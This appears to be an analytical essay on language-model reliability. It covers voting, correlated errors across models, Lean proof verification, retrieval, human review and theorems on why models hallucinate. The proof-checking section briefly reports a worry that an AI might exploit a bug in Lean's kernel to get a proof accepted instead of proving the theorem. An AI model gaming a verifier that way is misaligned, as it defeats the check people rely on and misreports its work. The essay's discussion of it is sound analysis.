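Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving cars to the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early car from what is now Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years after that ride and 34 years after the truck.

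Progress since then supports both sides. Patel spoke in October 2025 of thousands of cars driving themselves, and Waymo's published crash data show fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. But Waymo operates only in certain areas. Karpathy said it had very few cars, wasn't yet economical, and relied on remote staff more than passengers might expect, though he admitted he didn't know the details of its system. Nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. The companies achieved high reliability first in limited conditions, with people available for hard cases. A firm could introduce language models in the same way, by giving them one well-tested kind of form and sending unusual forms to a clerk.

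The comparison with self-driving cars makes progress in language models look slower than it need be. Patel puts the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles. That is a success rate above 99.999% per mile, and a car must come close to it before it can safely carry passengers without a driver. A language model can start with work where errors do little harm. It can also decline a question, whereas a car that can't continue may have to stop in traffic.

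Karpathy agreed with Patel that language models should be adopted faster than driverless cars, because copying software costs far less than building another car. Patel also suggested that car developers spent much of their time giving their systems basic perception and common sense, which language models now get from general training. If so, moving a model to a new kind of work might be like moving a driverless car to a new city. Karpathy replied that models still have many gaps and that this general ability doesn't come "completely out of the box".

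Other differences between driving and factual work favour the sceptics. Driving is one job, while factual work includes thousands, each with its own rare cases. Developers also have fewer failures to learn from in factual work, because an error in a spreadsheet may never be noticed, while a crash is hard to miss.

### Proposals for a different architecture

Gary Marcus thinks that a neural network trained on examples only approximates procedures that ordinary software carries out exactly. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model that still made multiplication mistakes after its developers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus wrote that the product of 47,323 and 19,223 is always 909,690,029, with "no partial credit for coming close".

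Marcus laid out his alternative in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, which Simanaitis (2025) summarises in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*. He wants systems to have a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they work, and to start with some core knowledge instead of learning everything from scratch. He also favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and uses different tools for different problems. In 2026 he was still calling for neurosymbolic AI and world models, and argued that software verification matters more than ever now that people use language models to write code.

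Developers have already adopted part of the neurosymbolic approach by giving models calculators and other tools. So even if Marcus is right about what a network lacks, products built on it could still become reliable. In most current systems, however, the network controls whether the calculator is used and what is entered, whereas a stricter neurosymbolic design could make the rules compulsory.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, left the company in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to build a different kind of system, based on world models. He defines a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that will follow (Brown University, 2026). A system can use these predictions to compare plans before it acts. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that this is "the only way to build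 an agentic system that is reliable". He has also argued that errors multiply as a language model's output gets longer, but his case for world models doesn't depend on that.

AMI Labs trains its models on data from cameras and other sensors. Much of that data is unpredictable in detail, like the exact movement of leaves on a tree. The models therefore predict an abstract description of what will happen, leaving out the unpredictable details. The company names factory control, robotics and healthcare as uses where reliability matters.

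LeCun's statements in 2026 are more about the physical world than office work. In July he said language models were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In October he told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough wouldn't come from language models. But he also said language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

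A world model might stop an agent from issuing a refund twice, because it could predict what the second payment would do to the account. But it wouldn't help with a fact like the number of elevator operators in 1980, which can't be worked out from an understanding of cause and effect. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* gives about five years as the expected wait for a product that LeCun's company can sell. If reliability did require his world-model architecture, the optimists' deadline of about 2030 would probably pass before anyone could buy it.

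### What AI researchers expected

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers about these problems for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Around 60% of respondents disagreed that "either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved". In the report, factuality means that a system doesn't output false statements. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 53% were in North America.

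Those words are the report's summary of the answers. Its chapter on factuality omits the question, the definition of "soon" and the number of people who answered. That number could be well below 475, since only slightly more than 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning. In the same chapter, 59% agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined, so a forecast of when someone will solve it is hard to interpret. Such a survey can't support the chapter's opening statement that "most scientists are pessimistic."

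The researchers' views are relevant to the proposals by Marcus and LeCun. When rating ways to improve factuality, 73% called research on new neural network architectures important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. Among those who answered a question about symbolic techniques, 61.8% said at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to use them.

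The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Many forecasts by AI experts have since turned out to be too slow. It is also possible to expect a large drop in errors without expecting anyone to "solve" factuality soon. The subject was still on the society's agenda in July 2026, when *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) announced a discussion of why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". The announcement doesn't show whether researchers have changed their minds, because it described an event and didn't report a new survey.

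### People make mistakes too

A common reply to the sceptics is that employers already rely on people who make mistakes. One reader of Arachne commented that companies manage human unreliability by adding more people, such as the testers and reviewers who catch enough of programmers' mistakes to keep errors at an acceptable level. The reader thought that several models could check one another's work in the same way. If so, the accuracy of the whole process matters more than the accuracy of any one model, as it does with people.

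Sceptics answer that human errors are easier to anticipate. A manager knows that a new clerk will struggle with unusual invoices and that everyone gets careless late on a Friday, whereas a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. This is plausible, but Rabanser and colleagues tested only AI agents, so their results can't show that people fail more predictably. The sceptics have a stronger argument about scale. A thousand accountants make different mistakes, while a flaw in one widely used model can put the same mistake into every client's books.

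People also answer for their errors. An accountant can lose a licence, and an insurer may compensate the client. Whom users blame depends partly on habit. Evans recalls a Motorola executive saying in 2005 that people blamed themselves when they dropped an iPod but blamed the maker when they dropped a phone, even if both devices contained the same fragile disk. Users have learned to expect computers to be right, and they may judge a model's mistake more harshly than a colleague's.

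A company that sells a model could promise to pay for the model's errors. Suppose it covers $900 of each $1,000 loss on a task where a correct answer saves the customer $20. The customer then breaks even if the model is right about 83% of the time, instead of 98%. But at 95% accuracy the promise would cost the seller an average of $45 per answer, more than the $20 a correct answer saves. At 99.9% accuracy it would cost an average of 90 cents per answer.

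## The case that checking the output can supply the missing reliability

Some researchers think a language model's error rate matters less than optimists and sceptics suppose, because people rely on a whole system, which can be more reliable than the model inside it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that models can't guarantee correct answers even when they reason step by step, according to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*. He favours pairing them with outside programs that check each proposed answer, with the model trying again until one passes. Google's AlphaProof, built to solve Math Olympiad problems, works this way.

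Checking can supply the missing reliability only if it catches most of the model's errors and takes much less effort than doing the work again. The common methods (voting, automatic checking, looking up documents and human review) differ widely in both respects.

### Asking the model again

The cheapest method is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose that a model is wrong 5% of the time and that its errors in separate runs are independent. In three runs, the majority can be wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of

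3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

With seven runs the figure falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose that every run makes the same mistake on 2.5% of the questions, and only the other half of the errors vary from run to run. Three runs then leave an error rate of about 2.7%, and no number of runs can push it below 2.5%. An employer who needs 98% accuracy could therefore get it by voting in the first case but not in this one.

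*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a single run is more likely to be wrong than right. On those questions, extra votes lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a vote of three runs is right 35% of the time and a vote of 101 only about 2%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the problems in a hard science test.

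Step-by-step reasoning both helps and hurts voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. Turning reasoning on cut the share of problems where fewer than half the answers were right from about 37% to 14%. But the remaining wrong answers were more alike. On one mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% to 49%.

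Voting over eight answers removed only about a quarter of the errors on that test across all eight models Althoubi studied, with or without reasoning. If the errors had been independent, voting would have removed most of them. These were fairly small open models, but the month-long test of Claude Opus 5.5 described earlier suggests the same, since the model's answers seldom switched between right and wrong from run to run.

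### Asking a different model

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes.

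Newer models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or about 5%. A vote can't pick an answer that no model gave, so no vote among these models could have exceeded 95% accuracy. (With only 17 such problems, the true share could lie anywhere between 3% and 8%.)

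Majority voting often misses correct answers that at least one model gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and weaker models that share an error can outvote the one model that is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same set of items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Together, their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

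Choosing models that differ helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, picked groups of five models whose writing had little structure in common. When answering by majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

Many companies now use one model to check another, and the same problem limits this too. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

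p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. This difference barely changed the share of false claims that both models accepted (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them), because the models' individual error rates mattered more.

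If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the formula implies that the second model would be right on 95% of the first one's mistakes. That share falls to 70% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 61% at 0.36. In the earlier example of a $1,000 error, even a free check has to catch 62% of a 95%-accurate model's errors, so a second model would narrowly pass at the lower correlation and narrowly fail at the higher one.

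### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab (2025) show how well voting can work. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their version had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves.

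Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position. For every move, the software collected replies until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed that answer on to the next call. It threw away replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to ramble and break the format.

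A lead of three votes is enough because each vote added to the required lead reduces the chance of error. If the model is wrong with probability e and all its wrong answers agree, the wrong answer reaches a lead of k votes first with a probability of roughly (e/(1 − e))^k. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the model would make about a thousand mistakes over the puzzle's million moves without voting. Requiring a lead of three cuts the risk to about one in a billion per move, or one in 1,000 for the whole puzzle. A lead of four would keep the total risk at about one in 1,000 over a billion moves.

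The system finished the puzzle without an error, but the errors in the model's individual replies weren't fully independent. The model did much worse on a few moves than on the rest, for no apparent reason, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the first two votes, the model was wrong both times on more moves than chance would explain. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of these moves.

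The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Its rules are complete, the position contains all the information the model needs, and the strategy in the prompt determines the right move every time. The researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they already knew the answer to each step. A short ordinary program would also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested the execution of a plan and left out the insight needed to find one. They also leave open how many important tasks can be split into steps this simple.

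Some office work comes close, such as copying thousands of entries from one ledger format to another, but settling insurance claims doesn't. Nobody can write a strategy in advance that settles every claim, and if a form is ambiguous, the same misreading may win every vote.

### Programs that check programs

Ordinary software can check a model's output without being prone to the same errors. A programmer can write tests that compare the code's results on chosen inputs with the correct ones, and the model can then rewrite the code until it passes. This makes a capable model reliable. If a model writes a correct program in 75% of independent attempts, five attempts will include at least one correct program 99.9% of the time, and the tests will identify it.

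The tests also have to reject wrong programs. If they accept one wrong program in ten, about 3% of this model's accepted programs will be wrong. For a model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts, the figure is 47%. Tests that miss errors are therefore much more dangerous with a weak model, because it writes many more wrong programs.

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, which is far too many to test, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The new code passed its test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

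Lean is best known for checking mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for software to check it exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

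On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. Nobody could have read it line by line, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several independent proof checkers had accepted it.

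They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects every proof, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. He wrote a new checker, along with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof. The model that wrote the 17 million lines may have made many mistakes while working, but none remain in the finished proof.

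### Whether the proof proves the right thing

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Lean blog Xena, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for whole numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement even though it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would quickly find this mistake, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended could go unnoticed, because the proof would succeed.

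Mismatches like this do occur. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 papers with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an open question since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who hears that such a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily trust the wrong result. The papers without code can also contain ordinary errors, and three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error.

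The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check, because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. The statement is harder to check in a recent formal proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. In November, Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The mathematician Terence Tao has helped to set up a public registry for such proofs. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists the match between the formal and informal statements among the things a user has to check, along with whether the proof compiles and whether it relies on hidden extra assumptions.

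The same division of labour would apply in an office. A proof could establish that a payroll program follows the tax rules as someone has written them in code, but not that those coded rules match the law or that an employee worked the hours on the timesheet. A proof also can't produce the number of elevator operators in 1980, which has to be looked up in a census table.

### Looking the answer up

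For facts like that one, the best check is a source, and retrieval can add it to the prompt. In 2024, legal publishers were advertising this method as a cure for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of them. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate tool, and it gave a correct and properly supported answer 65% of the time.

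Many of the errors were misreadings of real documents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided, and in another answer it credited a court with a position that the defendant had announced. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Such errors are harder to spot than an invented case because the citation leads to a real document, which the reader has to study to see the problem.

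Searching adds errors of its own. Retrieval software typically represents each text as a long list of numbers and looks for the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the question. When several documents have similar numbers, it may fetch the wrong one, according to Communications of the ACM. In law, two rulings can use nearly the same words although only one is still valid. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was hiding citations to overruled cases, which would have removed the clue readers needed to notice the error.

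These rates describe products from spring 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current tools are wrong. Models have since become better at reading. Queen and Zou found that newer models no longer overlook facts in the middle of a long text. But even a model that reads perfectly will give a wrong answer if the search returns an overruled case or the collection doesn't contain the answer. If the search finds the right document 97% of the time and the model reads it correctly 98% of the time, the answer is right only 95% of the time.

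### Checking by people

When a program can't check an answer, a person has to. The Princeton researchers behind the reliability tests described earlier accept less reliable agents when someone reviews their work, but they want companies to set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before using agents without review. The lower standard for reviewed agents makes sense only if reviewers catch the errors.

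Even specialists find this kind of checking hard. To test their own grading, Magesh and colleagues had another grader relabel 48 of the answers as correct, incomplete or hallucinated, using the same written criteria. The new labels matched the old ones 85% of the time. If each answer has only one correct label, at least one grader was wrong whenever the two disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 7%. These graders' main task was to find errors. In ordinary scientific publishing, where reviewers also have other things to consider, moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references that Yin found.

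Neither result shows what happens as models improve and errors become rarer. A reviewer who reads 100 answers a day will find five errors a day if the model is 95% accurate, but only about one a week at 99.8%. Reviewers would probably be less alert in the second case.

Review also becomes harder to justify as models become more accurate. The $10 check in the earlier example catches nine in ten of the $1,000 errors, so at 95% accuracy it prevents an average loss of $45 per answer. At 99.8% it prevents an average loss of only $1.80, which is less than the check costs, and a sensible employer would stop paying for it. This does little harm when an error costs $1,000, since a model that accurate is worth using without checks.

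Missed errors are a serious problem when each one costs $2 million and the work requires 99.999% accuracy. To reach that level, a model that is 99.9% accurate would need a reviewer who catches 99% of its errors, even though only one in every 1,000 answers contains one. An employer could test the reviewer by planting known errors among the answers, but the reviewer would have to catch about 300 in a row to demonstrate a 99% catch rate.

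Shorter answers would be easier to check. Westlaw's tool wrote 350 words on average, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a careful lawyer has to check every claim and citation separately. It would help even more if the model flagged its doubtful answers, so that the reviewer could check only those. The Princeton researchers found that newer agents' average confidence has moved closer to their success rate. On some tests, however, the agents have become worse at telling which tasks they will fail, so a reviewer who checks only the flagged answers will miss many of the errors.

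## Does the architecture set a minimum error rate?

Checking would matter less if developers could train the errors away. Several theorems seem to rule this out, but none sets a minimum error rate for the transformer in particular. The statistical theorems apply to a model of any design that has learned only to imitate its training text. The others apply to every computer program and don't specify how often it will be wrong.

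### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that imitates text well must generate some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model trained on many such posts can write new ones that look just as plausible, but almost all of them will be false, because plausible lunches far outnumber the ones people actually ate.

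Suppose the training text contains a million posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about half of any further posts from the same source will report lunches the model hasn't read about, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to keep meeting new ones. A model that imitates the source closely has to write about unfamiliar lunches about as often, so about half of its posts will be false. It may still remember every post it has read, including those about lunches mentioned only once. The number of those lunches matters only because it indicates how many others are missing from the training text.

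Kalai and Vempala call such an imitator calibrated, meaning that the statements it writes with a given probability turn up about that often in the source. This kind of calibration concerns what a model writes, not how confident it claims to be. With 99% probability, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ S − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

Here S is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C is the model's departure from calibration, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of similar falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. For lunches, the last two terms are tiny. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so 300F/H alone is about 0.82, which makes the bound almost useless.

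The proof by Kalai and Vempala does not depend on the transformer, so another architecture with the same training would face the same minimum error rate. Different training can lower it. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can reduce it after pretraining by making the model imitate its training text less closely.

The bound also exempts much of what an office needs. There is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, or about calculations, which follow rules. The same goes for summaries of a document in the prompt, because the document itself shows which statements are false. References to publications should be safe too, since authors, publishers and indexes all mention them. Models nevertheless invented many references in 2023. Kalai and Vempala suspected limited capacity, which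 a better model could overcome, and the strongest models have since almost stopped inventing references, as Queen and Zou found. (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also ties hallucination to the efficient use of storage space.)

### From judging statements to writing them

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take this quiz: if it gives a statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as judged valid. Then

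error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the source. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of two arises because each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the quiz, but a model that accepts one also writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Rejecting valid statements leads to errors as well. The model gives each rejected valid statement a probability of at most 1/E, so together they get at most V/E. But a calibrated model gives all rejected statements, valid and false, about the same total probability as they have in the source, so the rest must go to false ones.

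Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays that people ask for and has no information about the rest. It does no better than a coin toss on the unknown ones, so it gets 10% of the quiz wrong. Its error rate when it writes must therefore be about twice that, or 20%. The correction V/E is only about half a percentage point, because each person has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones.

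Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data. If a model learns from a billion examples and 20% of them are birthdays that appear only once, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19%. They show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20%, so the bound can't be raised much. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the minimum, because the model also has to imitate the examples that give a date.

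An architecture sets a minimum error rate when it can't represent the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the prompt is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", the model uses only the words "out of". It can't predict "her mind" for one and "his mind" for the other, so it will be wrong at least half the time. Later architectures removed this limit. The transformer has a similar weakness in counting letters, because it reads text as tokens, but step-by-step reasoning gets around that without a new architecture.

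### Why models keep guessing after further training

Further training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but developers also want high test scores. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader rates answers from 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so declining may still score worse than making something up.

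Adding tools such as a search engine doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so when a search finds nothing useful, the model still scores better on average by guessing than by declining to answer.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose the scoring rule described earlier, with a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

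p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies this to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.) In the earlier example of a $1,000 error and a $20 saving, the matching penalty would be 50 points.

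Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, call a test whose prompt states the scoring rule an "open rubric" evaluation. They repeated OpenAI's earlier comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini again got more questions right (20.6% against 16.0%) and far more wrong. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got more right than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%), which shows that its lower score on the ordinary test had come from declining to guess.

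They then tried a simple safeguard on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. On the ordinary test, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With the scoring rule in the prompt, a version of the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

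The experiment shows that different scoring would favour a more cautious system, but it didn't involve retraining a model, so we can't conclude that developers who adopted this scoring would produce models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so outside a test the model has to estimate how much an error would matter. And the incentive to guess doesn't obviously explain why models sometimes fail to use information they have, as the July 2026 tests of four developers' models showed.

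### A proof that covers every computer program

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much broader claim. It uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper's proof has four steps.

1. List the models one per row, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
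2. List every possible question, one per column, and fill in each model's answers.
3. Read down the diagonal: the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer on the diagonal.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
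| Model 2 | 4 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 7 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Here each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues make the correct answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 to n. The correct answer to question 3, for example, differs from the answers of models 1, 2 and 3. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 1,000 is wrong on every question from the thousandth onwards.

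The argument uses only the questions and the answers, so it applies equally to a transformer, a system built on world models, a set of hand-written rules and a pocket calculator. It is therefore not a reason to prefer one of them to another.

The theorem's weak point is its definition of a correct answer. Xu and colleagues construct the correct answers from the models' outputs, whereas the number of elevator operators in 1980 doesn't depend on any model's output. For any single model, a computer could also calculate the set of correct answers constructed against it, so some other program would get every question right. The theorem therefore shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not whether a model can be right about the questions people ask in this one.

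Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so their conclusion also holds in the real world. They also give examples of tasks too long for any existing model, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 40 the list has more than a trillion entries. But no person could finish that list either, and a model that replies that it is too long hasn't hallucinated. They say the main theorem doesn't apply to models that get extra information about the right answers from databases or search engines, as many current products do.

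Others often omit these limits when they report the result. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents hallucination as "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a journalist's report that hallucinations "can't be stopped". But infinitely many errors can be very rare. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but a user will meet one only about once in a million questions.

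Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can push the probability of a hallucination below any target, whatever the correct answers are. They assume that the answers in the training data are correct and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters.

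No company could collect that much data, and Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could manage with much less without some assumption about language or the facts. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a real model's errors to be rare, but it does show that a model can make infinitely many errors without making them often. If a product hallucinates too often, the cause is its data, training method or computing power, all of which developers can try to improve.

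### What a model gives up by never being wrong

It is easy to build a program that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator don't cover. Such a program is of little use to anyone with a new question.

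In some areas of mathematics and logic, no program can avoid this trade-off. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers formal theories strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a theory can prove some statements and refute others, but it can't settle all of them. A program could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time. It would eventually find one if the theory settles the statement, but otherwise it would search forever. A program that must always reply will sometimes give a wrong answer or say "I don't know" about a statement the theory settles.

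This limits any learner, including one with a completely different architecture, but only in the worst case. Imamura doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate, and points out that the limit doesn't apply to some theories. For example, a known procedure correctly decides every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, so the limit doesn't affect a task like adding up a column of invoices.

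Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data alone doesn't solve the problem. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because a "fact" in that setting is a statement that the source contains. A model that learned from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it was true. The proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which is reasonable for what a stranger ate for lunch but not for a sum that the model can work out.

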